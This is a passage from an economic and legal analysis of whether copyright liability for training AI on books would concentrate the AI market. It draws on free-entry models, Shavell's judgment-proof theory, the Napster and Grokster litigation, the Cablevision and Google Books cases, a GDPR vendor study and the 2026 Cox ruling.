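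They also define "barrier to entry" narrowly, as a cost that hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than a policy meant to remove it would. A $500 million bill for licences might not meet that definition, but it could still reduce the number of firms. The market they call fiercely competitive is also very concentrated. In the figures they cite for December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use, Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 4,130, more than twice the 1,800 threshold.

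Data may still have little to do with that concentration. Barnett wrote in Bloomberg Law's *AI Ecosystem Poses IP Risk and Antitrust Considerations* (2024) that it costs much more to enter the market for large models than the market for applications, mostly because of cloud computing and specialised chips. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and some are paid more than a million dollars a year. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* warns that the winners may be the companies that already dominate the markets AI developers rely on for supplies such as compute and for access to customers. Among the start-ups that Abbott and Marar list, Anthropic had raised $5 billion by March 2024, while Aleph Alpha, Mistral, Cohere and AI21 Labs had each raised between $321 million and $641 million. Of these five, only Anthropic is now among the makers of the strongest models, though investors may also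 have backed it because it had the better team.

The free-entry formula, *n* = √(*S*/*F*) − 1, shows why liability could have almost no effect on the number of firms when compute is expensive. If the market size *S* stays at $100 billion but the fixed cost *F* is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the formula gives 2.16, so there is room for two firms. Adding $0.5 billion for licences and legal work lowers the result to 2.09, which still means two firms. When *F* was $1 billion, the same $0.5 billion reduced the number from nine to seven.

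A large enough liability bill can increase concentration. With two firms in the market, each earns $11.11 billion before fixed costs, so both can stay as long as liability adds no more than $1.11 billion to each firm's costs.

| Cost of liability per firm | Total fixed cost | Result of the formula | Number of firms | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 2.16 | 2 | $1.11 billion |
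| $0.5 billion | $10.5 billion | 2.09 | 2 | $0.61 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $11.5 billion | 1.95 | 1 | $13.5 billion |

The last row treats the amount of Anthropic's settlement as a cost that every firm must pay to stay in the market. This cost reduces the market from two firms to one and raises the price from 33 to 50 cents. High compute costs make a given liability bill less likely to force a firm out, but each exit matters much more in a market of two or three firms.

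The argument therefore holds only if liability is small compared with the cost of compute. Liability would be larger than that cost if it matched one estimate of what the data is worth. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) calculated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a novel. Even at that rate, the data for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. For three of the ten companies they examined, it would have cost more than a year's revenue. They conclude that only the wealthiest companies could afford to pay.

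This estimate is the cost of replacing the text. A licence could be much cheaper, because an author who has already written a novel may accept very little for another use of it. A court award could be much higher. Anthropic's settlement was about $3,000 per title, twenty times the estimate for a novel. Nobody can say that liability is small compared with compute costs without knowing which works a developer must pay for and at what price.

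Legal exposure may also make compute harder to obtain. In *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, Barnett reports that technically competitive newcomers can generally secure funding, chips and cloud services. But they rely on investors and partners for these, and an investor who fears a large judgment may refuse to pay for the chips. A $500 million legal risk could then keep a firm out of the market even if it would otherwise raise $10 billion.

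### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because that is the most they can be made to pay.

In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* is the loss. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But a person whose assets *y* are less than *L* can lose only *y*, so if they are indifferent to risk, they minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and take less care. They also go ahead with an activity whenever its benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, even if the benefit is less than the full expected cost to society, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

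Suppose two developers are considering training on pirated books, with a 30% chance of a $1 billion judgment. A large company would gain $200 million from the books, but its expected loss is $300 million, so it declines. A start-up with assets of $100 million would gain only $50 million, but it can't lose more than its assets. Its expected loss is therefore 30% of $100 million, or $30 million, so it goes ahead. The start-up trains on better data than its larger competitor is willing to use, so liability narrows the gap between them.

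Statutory damages apply per work, but the threat also stops growing once they exceed what the company owns. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages for copying 40,000 books would take everything from a developer with $30 million, and copying another million would add nothing to what it could pay. Insurance is unlikely to make such a developer more careful, because people with few assets often don't buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person would never have had to bear.

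Shavell finds, however, that the problem is smaller under negligence law, where taking proper care removes liability altogether. The rule in *Bartz* has a similar effect, because a developer that buys and scans its books has a fair use defence for training on them. At $10 a copy, 40,000 second-hand books would cost $400,000, excluding scanning. Even a start-up that could not pay a judgment might rather spend that than risk losing $30 million.

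Small companies have other reasons to be careful. Owners lose their stake if a judgment bankrupts the company, and a company with $100 million in the bank may be worth $2 billion to them. Investors can also refuse to put in more money while a lawsuit is pending. Court orders bind a company even if it can't pay damages. A start-up ordered to stop using its only model could lose its whole business, while Google would still have its search engine if it received a similar order. US law can also hold executives personally liable for infringement they directed, and record companies sued Napster's investors as well as Napster.

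Shavell discusses several remedies of this kind, including criminal penalties and making shareholders or other connected parties pay. He also considers requiring anyone who engages in a risky activity to have a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may keep out people with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. If Congress used these requirements to close the loophole for poor AI developers, it would create the barrier to entry that Carrier and Slater fear.

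The theory applies poorly to frontier developers. A company that has raised enough money to train a frontier model is usually worth suing, so being judgment-proof can help a developer start but cannot protect it for long once it succeeds. Foreign developers may be an exception, since an American judgment is hard to collect from even a rich company if it has no assets in the United States.

The behavior of developers and copyright owners so far only partly fits the theory. Meta used LibGen even though it could have paid a very large judgment, so its wealth did not make it cautious. Barnett counted at least 37 copyright suits against AI developers in US federal courts from 2020 to April 2025. The defendants included OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, but also younger companies such as Cohere, Perplexity and the music generator Suno. These start-ups had raised enough money to be worth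 suing, however, and a count of lawsuits does not show how many poorer companies the owners did not sue.

### What these arguments predict

If Barnett is right, independent data companies should multiply after rulings and settlements that favour copyright owners, and they should sell the same datasets to several developers, including new companies. It would count against him if developers still produced most new data themselves, or if the data companies sold only to the three or four richest buyers.

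If compute, talent and distribution decide who competes, the number of frontier developers should change with chip prices and the supply of capital, and should change little after a large copyright judgment. Countries that allow training on copyrighted work without permission should have no more frontier developers than similar countries that require permission. Companies that stop developing frontier models should mostly blame the cost of compute or the loss of staff, and investors should offer developers facing copyright suits much the same terms as other developers.

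If being judgment-proof protects small developers, we would expect the youngest and poorest to use the riskiest data, and copyright owners to sue mostly companies with money. We would also expect developers to start buying licences as their companies become valuable, large companies to avoid datasets that small ones use openly, and small developers to rarely close because of a copyright claim.

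## What happened to digital music after Napster and Grokster

In 1999, record companies began a long series of copyright lawsuits against file-sharing start-ups. Most of those services closed, and a licensed market replaced them. When Anthropic settled with book authors in 2025, a reporter called the case "generative AI's Napster moment", according to the panel discussion *What's Past is Prologue* (2025). Lawyers have argued for years about whether the music lawsuits drove investors away, but have paid less attention to how many companies ended up sharing the market.

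### How Napster worked and why it lost

Shawn Fanning wrote Napster in 1999, shortly after finishing high school. Users searched a central database of the music files on each other's computers, then downloaded songs directly from one another, so Napster stored the index but not the songs. *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship* (Menell, 2025) recounts that Napster launched on June 1, 1999 with $50,000 of seed money and passed 25 million users the following year without a way of making money. Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, supported the copyright owners in the later Grokster case.

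A&M Records and seventeen other record companies sued Napster on December 6, 1999. Because Napster itself copied no songs, they accused it of contributory and vicarious infringement, the two kinds of secondary liability. On July 26, 2000, Chief Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop helping people exchange the companies' music without permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it considered the case, so Napster kept running.

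The Ninth Circuit upheld most of Patel's decision on February 12, 2001. It first held that Napster's users infringed copyright by reproducing songs when they downloaded them and distributing songs when they offered them. Napster had argued that many users were making fair use of music by sampling it before buying it or getting files of CDs they already owned. EFF's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster Inc*, an entry in an online legal treatise, explains that the court rejected both arguments because other people gained access to the same files. Napster was liable because it knew about infringing files, could have blocked them and benefited from the traffic.

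The appeals court told Patel to narrow her order, and she reissued it in March 2001. Napster now had to block all the songs that the record companies identified, and filtering out nearly all of them was not enough. Some people in the industry later said that the ruling was right but that requiring 100% effectiveness made any such service impossible, according to a review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship. Napster shut down in July 2001. The software company Roxio bought its remaining assets for $5 million and relaunched it as a paid service in October 2003, according to The Register's *Napster's back* (2003).

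### The lawsuits against Napster's investors

The venture capital firm Hummer Winblad put $15 million into Napster in May 2000 and installed Hank Barry, a technology lawyer, as chief executive to negotiate a deal with the labels. That autumn Napster began borrowing from Bertelsmann, a German media group that owned a major record company. Bertelsmann lent about $85 million in all to turn Napster into a paid service.

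In 2003 record companies sued Napster's investors Bertelsmann and Hummer Winblad, and music publishers also sued Bertelsmann. The plaintiffs argued that the investors shared responsibility for the infringement because they had kept Napster running and, in Hummer Winblad's case, supplied its chief executive. Techdirt's *Napster Suit Unnerves Venture Capitalists* (2003) described alarm among investors and quoted one person who wondered whether ordinary shareholders might be next. That fear was exaggerated, because the claims depended on the investors' role in running or sustaining Napster, not merely on owning shares.

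Bertelsmann settled with Universal for $60 million in 2006, and with Warner for $110 million and the music publishers for $130 million in 2007. It also settled with EMI for an undisclosed sum. Its $85 million loan to Napster cost it at least another $300 million in settlements. Hummer Winblad also settled for an undisclosed amount.

An investor can normally lose only the money it puts in, and venture capital depends on this because most start-ups fail. Suppose a fund invests $10 million in a company with a one in ten chance of returning $200 million. The expected return is $20 million, so the expected profit is $10 million. If there is also a 30% chance of a lawsuit that costs the fund 3.5 times its investment, as Bertelsmann's settlements did, the expected legal cost is $10.5 million, more than the expected profit. Suing investors, one of the remedies Shavell discussed for companies that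 cannot pay, therefore makes entry more expensive for start-ups that rely on outside money.

### Grokster and the inducement rule

The next file-sharing companies designed their products around the Napster ruling. Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised developers to build in "plausible deniability" about what users were doing. He suggested dividing functions such as search and security among several companies and offering no customer support, since helping a user infringe would count as evidence. Grokster, Morpheus and KaZaA controlled no central index. Instead, each user's program searched other users' computers directly. The companies made money from pop-up advertisements.

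Menell calls this advice cynical and notes that the resulting programs exposed users to spyware and could let strangers find their tax returns. The advice was also a predictable response to a rule that based liability on what a company knew and could control. The lawsuit against Napster had removed the most efficient design and encouraged one that was harder to supervise or to turn into a paid service.

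Lower courts ruled for Grokster, relying on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about Sony's Betamax video recorder, which protected the seller of a device "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the justices held Grokster liable for inducement because it had taken active steps to encourage infringement, such as marketing its software to former Napster users. A company that promotes a product for infringement is therefore liable even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster closed in November 2005.

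### What Carrier's interviewees remembered

Michael Carrier, who warned with Slater in 2025 that licensing duties would entrench the largest AI companies, studied Napster's aftermath in 2012. He interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. All had worked in digital music during or after the Napster case, according to *Carrier (2012)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's catalogue of copyright research. He chose them for their seniority and direct experience, so they were not a random sample of people who had considered starting a music company. The interviewees named in TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* include Barry of Napster and the founders of AudioGalaxy, MP3tunes and Seeqpod, as well as Hilary Rosen, who had run the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA),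 the labels' trade body.

Carrier treated the Napster injunction as a natural experiment because it was the first court order against a peer-to-peer service. He concluded that the injunction had reduced innovation and turned digital music into a venture capital "wasteland".

Several founders said they had tried to follow the law and still failed. One service could block close to 100% of the files the labels named, but the labels insisted on all of them. Another had several million users and interest from leading venture capital firms when the labels sued. It offered to let the labels charge any price and take any percentage, but they said they wanted it closed. A third interviewee said his company had been "Spotify five years ago" and had based everything on the law. He said he was sued personally once the RIAA realised the company might have succeeded.

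Asking for a licence first did not necessarily help. One interviewee said that the labels would not license a service without traffic. Once a service had traffic, the labels wanted payment for its past infringement, and the amount grew with each month of negotiation. Other start-ups got licences, but the labels demanded $10 million or $20 million in advance from companies they expected to fail. A senior label executive admitted setting advances and guarantees so high that companies went "belly up".

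That admission is stronger evidence than a founder's complaint because the speaker had no obvious reason to invent it. A 2011 contract between Sony Music and Spotify, which leaked in 2015, also gives some support for the size of the advances, which are a fixed cost, like legal bills. It provided for up to $42.5 million in advances over three years.

Interviewees described statutory damages as "effectively infinite". Jotwell's reviewer gives the example of Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube over 160,000 works. At $150,000 per work, damages could have reached $24 billion. Google, YouTube's owner, could afford to fight the suit, but a start-up facing such a claim would be more likely to close.

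The threats could also be personal. One founder recalled the labels saying they would sue him instead of his company, and that his defense would cost $15 million to $20 million. Another was told it was too bad he had children who would want to go to college. According to another account, a process server, the person who delivers legal papers, broke into one company's office.

Carrier also asked why the labels had been so slow to sell music online. Mass Law Blog's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012) summarises the answers. The labels regarded retailers such as Walmart as their customers, one had spent $1 billion on trucks to deliver CDs, and executives did not want to risk their bonuses on an untested business. Vague old contracts were another obstacle, and labels sometimes did not know who owned the rights or could not find the owners. Transaction costs were therefore a problem even for companies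 that had spent decades buying and selling music rights.

### The record industry's reply

*Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*, a 2013 reply to Carrier by Steven Marks, then general counsel of the RIAA, describes the years after Napster as a success. In the 1990s, people could listen to the radio or buy a CD or cassette. By 2013 they could use more than 500 digital services, ten times as many as a decade earlier. US digital revenue had grown from less than $200 million to more than $4 billion in nine years, and record companies got almost 60% of their income from digital services.

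Marks also disputes the claim about investment. While the Supreme Court was considering Grokster, the venture capital industry's trade association warned that a ruling against the company would be devastating for new products. But media and entertainment's share of American venture capital rose from 4.6% before the decision to 7.1% afterwards. Investors put more than $1 billion into music companies in 2011 and 2012 combined.

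He finds Carrier's alternative history implausible as well. Napster had gone to court to avoid needing licences, so he sees no reason it would have bought them after winning. Courts had also found that several of the people Carrier called innovators had encouraged infringement on a huge scale.

In *Copyright and Innovation*, a rejoinder published the same year, Carrier objects that the investment figure covers far more than digital music, including films, televisions, game consoles, sports facilities and online news. He adds that the $1 billion for 2011 and 2012 came after the "lost decade" he had described. He also thinks it odd for the RIAA to take credit for the new services, since the labels had sued so many of the companies that tried to build them, as well as the maker of Rio, an early portable MP3 player.

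Marks had dismissed the interviews as anonymous speculation. Carrier replied that he had named the interviewees but not matched them to their quotations, although many were willing to be identified. He had sent all 31 interviewees the passages he planned to use. Twenty-eight confirmed them or suggested small corrections, and the law review checked the other three people's quotations against recordings.

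### What the evidence supports on investment

Carrier's checks are good evidence that his interviewees said these things, but not that their memories of events about ten years earlier were accurate. A founder whose company failed may prefer to blame a lawsuit rather than a poor product, and an investor may remember avoiding music because of Napster when other worries mattered just as much. Technology and label executives agreed with each other, which reduces this problem, but they could also have come to share an explanation by reading the same press coverage for a decade.

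Timing is a bigger problem for Carrier. American technology shares peaked in March 2000, four months before Patel's injunction, and then collapsed along with venture capital of every kind. Investment in digital music would have fallen even if Napster had won. To separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the crash, Carrier would have had to compare digital music companies with similar start-ups that did not depend on copyrighted music, much as Josh Lerner's study of the Cablevision ruling on remote video recorders compared the United States with Europe. His evidence is more convincing on how the lawsuits discouraged investors than on how much investment they prevented.

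Marks's investment figures have problems beyond the one Carrier raised. Marks writes that investment in media and entertainment grew by more than 50% after Grokster, but that is the growth in the sector's *share* of venture capital. His footnote gives dollar totals of $1.41 billion for 2004 and $1.97 billion for 2012, an increase of 40% in eight years, or about 4% a year. The comparison suggests that Grokster did not cause another collapse, at least across this broad sector. Because the starting share of 4.6% dates from after Napster's closure, the comparison cannot show whether Napster's defeat had already driven money out of music.

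The revenue figures are accurate, but the comparison starts in 2003, when Apple opened its download store and digital revenue was almost nothing. Much of the new income replaced CD sales. If $4 billion was almost 60% of the industry's revenue in 2012, the total was about $7 billion, roughly half the 1999 total. Piracy accounts for some of that fall, which is one reason the labels sued. Carrier cites surveys in which people who shared files bought more music than other people, but keen listeners probably share more and buy more.

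Marks and Carrier also disagree about what would have happened if Napster had won. Carrier's interviewees thought that losing the case would have forced the labels to make a deal. Napster would have paid them an advance and a monthly fee for each user, and its central index would have shown which musicians to pay. Menell considers such a deal impossible. To pay the labels, Napster would have had to charge its users, who could then have moved to a free service such as Aimster, launched in August 2000. A ruling for Napster would have made these rivals legal too, so nobody could have stopped them from undercutting it.

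Menell's argument is hard to rebut for file sharing, but it does not apply to every technology that the labels opposed. The RIAA lost its case against the maker of the Rio in 1999, which left Apple free to sell the iPod two years later. The iPod then created customers for licensed downloads. Picker, in *Copyright and Innovation*, thinks Carrier says little about the useful question, which is which copyright rules encourage new ways to distribute works.

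The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Lawsuits probably kept start-ups and investors out of digital music for some years, although the size of the effect is unknown. A licensed market then grew quickly, and investment returned around 2011.

### How concentrated the licensed market became

The number of services and the amount of investment don't show how a market is divided. One service can have most of the customers even when there are five hundred.

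Apple opened the iTunes Store in April 2003 and sold 10 billion songs in seven years. Mass Law Blog calls Apple the ultimate beneficiary of the labels' strategy, because the lawsuits had removed Napster and discouraged its successors. Apple was new to selling music, but it was already a large company and made its profits from iPods. The market research firm NPD estimated that iTunes still had 63% of US music downloads in the last quarter of 2012, and Amazon 22%. These two shares alone add 63² + 22² = 4,453 to the HHI, about two and a half times the 1,800 threshold.

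Copy protection was a cause as well as lawsuits. The labels had insisted on it, and Apple's version worked on iPods but not on competing players, so customers who switched lost the use of their songs. Masnick writes in *When You Let Incumbents Veto Innovation, You Get Less Innovation* that the labels soon saw iTunes as a "problem". In 2007 and 2008 all four major labels let Amazon sell unprotected files that played on any device, before they gave Apple the same right for its whole catalogue. Many observers took this as an attempt to create a competitor to Apple. A few powerful sellers may therefore help a new buyer enter the market if they fear dependence on an existing one.

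Streaming made the market less concentrated. MIDiA Research, which tracks music subscriptions, put Spotify at 31% of the world's subscribers in mid-2021, Apple Music at 15%, Amazon and China's Tencent at 13% each, and YouTube Music at 8%. These shares give an HHI of about 1,600 to 1,700, just below the threshold, depending on how the smaller services divided the rest. The worldwide figure understates the concentration most listeners face, because Tencent's subscribers are almost all in China. If Tencent's subscribers are excluded from the total, the other four services alone give an HHI of about 1,875.

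Spotify is the best evidence that a start-up could enter the market under strict copyright enforcement. It was founded in Sweden in 2006, opened to the public in Europe in 2008 and reached the United States in July 2011, ten years after Napster closed. But the other four leading services belong to the technology giants Apple, Amazon, Tencent and Google. This mix fits Tang's argument about deep pockets better than the claim that only incumbents survive.

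Spotify also gave the labels part of the company. Masnick describes the labels' usual demands as a large advance, high royalties and "a big chunk of the equity". In Spotify's early days, the four major labels and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, together acquired just under a fifth of its shares for almost nothing. Sony still held 5.7% when Spotify listed its shares in 2018, and Warner sold its stake that year for $504 million.

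Masnick regards such stakes as a way to drain or control start-ups. They can also make entry possible, because a company with little cash can pay partly in shares, and the label then gains if the service grows. But a start-up needed every major label's catalogue, as Tang pointed out, so one that refused to give up a stake could not turn to another supplier. Copyright enforcement had preserved the labels' bargaining power while the companies buying from them entered and left the market.

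No one knows how concentrated the market would have been without the lawsuits. File sharing also favours large networks, since people go where they can find the most songs. Napster had tens of millions of users before anyone else had a comparable service. The labels' litigation may have kept any one file-sharing company from dominating for long. One of Carrier's interviewees said the labels always had somebody "at the top of the hit list", and named Napster, KaZaA, Grokster, LimeWire and Grooveshark.

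### How far the comparison extends to AI

Napster's users wanted particular songs, so it could not continue without the record labels' permission. A chatbot's users seldom want a particular book from its training data, and a developer that is refused permission can leave the book out or, under the ruling in *Bartz*, buy and scan a copy. Napster closed five months after losing its appeal, whereas Anthropic settled and still makes some of the strongest models. Napster's closure has so far been a poor guide to what happens to a developer that can afford such a settlement.

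Ownership was also more concentrated in music than it is in training text. In 2000 five record companies controlled most popular recordings, so a music service needed only a handful of agreements, but a refusal from any of the five could ruin it. Training text has millions of owners, so the obstacle is the cost of finding and paying them rather than any single refusal. The record companies had trouble establishing who owned their own recordings, which suggests how hard it would be to do this for training text. AI music companies are closer to Napster's position, because they sell songs and need the same few labels' catalogues.

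The legal difference is that Napster and Grokster were cases about secondary liability. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed that liability in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving subscribers whom they had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. A jury awarded them $1 billion, but the justices unanimously rejected the verdict. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that contributory liability requires intent: the company must have meant customers to infringe with its service. Knowing that some of them do, and failing to stop them, is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the company induced the infringement, as in Grokster, or that it provided a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses.

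Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had closed off other theories, such as aiding and abetting, without good reason. Under the majority's rule, the Ninth Circuit's finding that Napster knew of infringing files and left them in its index would no longer establish contributory liability. The labels might still have won by showing that Napster was built for infringement. They could also have relied on vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court declined to review in Cox.

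The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* helps AI companies when users ask a chatbot to reproduce song lyrics or a newspaper article. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts that developers of general-purpose tools will benefit, provided they do not market or design them for infringement. The decision makes it harder to win claims such as the music publishers' claim that Anthropic is responsible for lyrics generated by Claude's users. Copyright owners may respond by arguing that the developer itself makes the infringing copy, because its computers produce the text.

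Cox offers little help to a developer accused of copying books to train a model. Its new intent requirement does not apply to claims of direct infringement, so the developer still needs a fair use defence. A developer that downloads books from a shadow library is in much the same position as Napster's users, whom the Ninth Circuit held to be direct infringers. The record labels sued tens of thousands of people for sharing files in this way.

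The Cox decision may protect a developer's investors more than the developer. Investors do not copy the books, so a lawsuit like the one against Hummer Winblad would have to rely on secondary liability, and the plaintiff would now need to prove more than that the investor knew about the copying and funded the developer. If courts apply Cox this way, the threat of lawsuits against investors, one of the strongest deterrents Carrier's interviewees described, would be weaker for AI start-ups than it was for music companies.

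Cox helps the largest developers more than smaller ones because they were the most exposed to claims over users' infringements. It does not change a start-up's liability for the works it copied itself.

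## How other copyright and data rules changed who could enter a market

Carrier could not separate the effects of the Napster ruling from those of the technology crash, because both affected every American music start-up at about the same time. A ruling that applies in one region but not another allows a better test. In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) used such a ruling, from a copyright case that a technology company won.

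### The Cablevision ruling and venture capital

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued Cablevision for direct infringement, the same kind of claim that AI developers face over training. A trial judge ruled against Cablevision in March 2007, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed that decision in August 2008.

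Cloud computing companies also keep customers' files, including songs and films, on remote servers. Venture capitalists told Lerner and Rafert that they had worried about lawsuits against such start-ups, partly because record companies had sued Napster's investors. They said start-ups could not avoid this risk by buying licences because the negotiations cost too much. The ruling seems to have surprised the stock market. Over two days, shares in 25 cloud companies rose by 1.2% to 1.4% more than general market movements would predict.

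Lerner and Rafert compared venture investment in cloud companies in the United States, where the ruling applied, with investment in the European Union, where it did not. They measured cloud investment as a share of all venture investment in information technology, because that total varies widely from year to year. Their data cover 243 cloud companies, and the main comparison runs from 2006 to 2010.

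| Cloud companies' share of IT venture capital | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.18% | 6.34% | +3.16 |
| European Union | 1.17% | 1.76% | +0.59 |
| **Difference between the changes** | | | **+2.57** |

If the American share would otherwise have grown as much as the European one, the ruling accounts for the remaining 2.57 percentage points of growth. That was worth about $730 million over two and a half years, or $728 million after adjusting for economic growth and broadband use. Other versions of the calculation produced estimates as high as $1.3 billion.

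These estimates are imprecise. The standard error behind the $730 million figure implies a 95% range of roughly $100 million to $1.4 billion. The highest estimate is also hard to believe. American cloud companies raised an average of $131 million a quarter before the ruling and $185 million after it. If the ruling added $126 million a quarter, investment would have fallen by more than half without it. The financial crisis might have caused such a fall, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft were popularizing cloud services in the same years.

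Several details make it more likely that the ruling had some effect. Investment rose clearly in companies that store customers' files, which were the most exposed to copyright claims, but not in those that rent out software. It rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the Second Circuit's decisions are binding, than in the rest of the country. Internet companies in general saw no such increase.

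The European evidence is much weaker. In November 2008 a Paris court ruled against Wizzgo, an online video recorder, and awarded broadcasters more than €440,000. Wizzgo and similar French services closed. Lerner and Rafert estimate that French cloud companies lost about $16 million of venture investment over the next two years, and that German ones lost about $3 million after similar rulings there. But their data include no venture investment in French or German cloud companies in the years just before those rulings, so the estimated losses mean that investment grew less than in the rest of the EU.

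The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, helped pay for the study. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they could not observe what large companies invested, or whether weaker copyright reduced the supply of new films and music. They therefore cannot say whether society gained. They also measured funding rather than the number of competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google went on to dominate the rental of cloud servers, so easier funding for start-ups did not prevent concentration.

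The Cablevision case shows how a rich defendant can help poorer companies. Cablevision paid for its defense, and start-ups could then rely on the ruling for free. A fair use victory for OpenAI would help smaller developers in the same way. Such help may not last, though. The start-up Aereo based itself in New York, where the Cablevision ruling was binding, and designed its television service around it, but lost in the Supreme Court in 2014.

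### The Google Books settlement

Google tried to settle a copyright lawsuit on terms that would have protected only Google. It had begun scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and authors and publishers sued the following year. In 2008 the two sides agreed that Google would pay $125 million to settle, according to JURIST's *Federal judge rejects Google Books settlement* (2011). An amended version would have let Google continue scanning, sell access to out-of-print books and keep 37% of the revenue.

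The lawsuit was a class action, and a class settlement binds every member who does not opt out. Owners of out-of-print books who did nothing would therefore have given Google a licence to sell those books. Many of the books were orphan works, meaning that nobody knew who held the rights because the author had died or the publisher had closed. Their owners could not have responded to the settlement, and nobody could have negotiated a licence with them.

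Google's rights were non-exclusive, so any owner could also license a competitor, but competitors could not get licenses from owners nobody could find. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011, partly because it would have given Google "a de facto monopoly over unclaimed works". His opinion, *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (Chin, 2011), quotes a warning from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, that a competitor copying the same books would risk statutory damages. At the minimum of $750 per work, copying a million registered books would expose that competitor to $750 million in damages if the owners came forward. The Justice Department added that libraries would want a complete collection, so a seller without the orphan works could not compete effectively.

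Chin also objected that the lawsuit was about showing short snippets in search results, whereas the settlement covered the sale of whole books. He thought Congress should decide who looks after orphan works. Most of the roughly 500 submissions he received opposed the deal, and some 6,800 class members opted out. Amazon and Microsoft, which both competed with Google, were among the objectors.

The service never opened, so Chin could only predict its effect on the market. LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* observes that his decision made a Google monopoly less likely but also reduced the chance that anyone would ever build a comprehensive digital library.

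Chin separated payment for past copying from a licence for future sales, and AI settlements can be judged by the same distinction. A developer that pays only for past copying gets no right that its competitors lack. If a class settlement also licensed one developer to train on orphan works, meaning books whose rights holders can't be traced, it would create the barrier that worried Chin, and only a rich developer could afford that licence. Chin suggested limiting the settlement before him to owners who opted in, which would have removed the monopoly because no company would have been licensed to use the orphan works.

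### Data protection and the choice of supplier

Data protection law can affect demand, contrary to the assumption in the entry model discussed earlier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies collect and share personal data, and fines for large companies can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. Regulators could enforce it from May 25, 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor's servers, so software can record which vendors a site uses. The researchers scanned the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, more than 27,000 different sites in total. They ran 14 scans between late May and early December 2018, using a connection that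 appeared to be in France.

The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. In the measure of concentration, each vendor's market share is its share of all links between sites and vendors.

| Type of vendor | HHI before the deadline | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
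| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | –1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | –0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | –3.6% |

Websites mostly dropped smaller vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, the concentration index for all vendors fell by 6%. Concentration also rose on sites without privacy pop-ups, so visitors refusing consent do not explain the increase. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites preferred large vendors because those vendors had better products or seemed less of a legal risk.

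By the end of the year the overall figures had returned to their starting point, although advertising remained more concentrated. One likely reason is weak enforcement, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020. Another is that websites had already been adding vendors year after year. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the GDPR also covers foreign sites aimed at Europeans and some sites changed their practices for everyone. Their figures for the first week are the most convincing, because three-quarters of the fall in vendors came within days of the deadline. They did not observe prices or whether any vendors went out of business.

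Copyright risk could affect AI customers in a similar way. A bank that worries about being sued over AI-generated text may choose a large developer that can promise to pay the bank's legal costs, because a start-up's promise is worth less. Concentration could then increase even if no copyright owner sued the start-up. The rebound in 2018 suggests this effect would fade if customers saw few lawsuits.

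### Safe harbours and statutory licences

Judges and legislators have also changed copyright law in ways that let new companies in. Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, distinguishes two methods. The first is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets a certain standard. The Betamax decision created one for devices with substantial lawful uses, and a 1998 statute protects websites that remove infringing uploads after copyright owners report them. The second is a statutory licence, which lets a company use works without the copyright owner's permission if it pays a fee set under the law.

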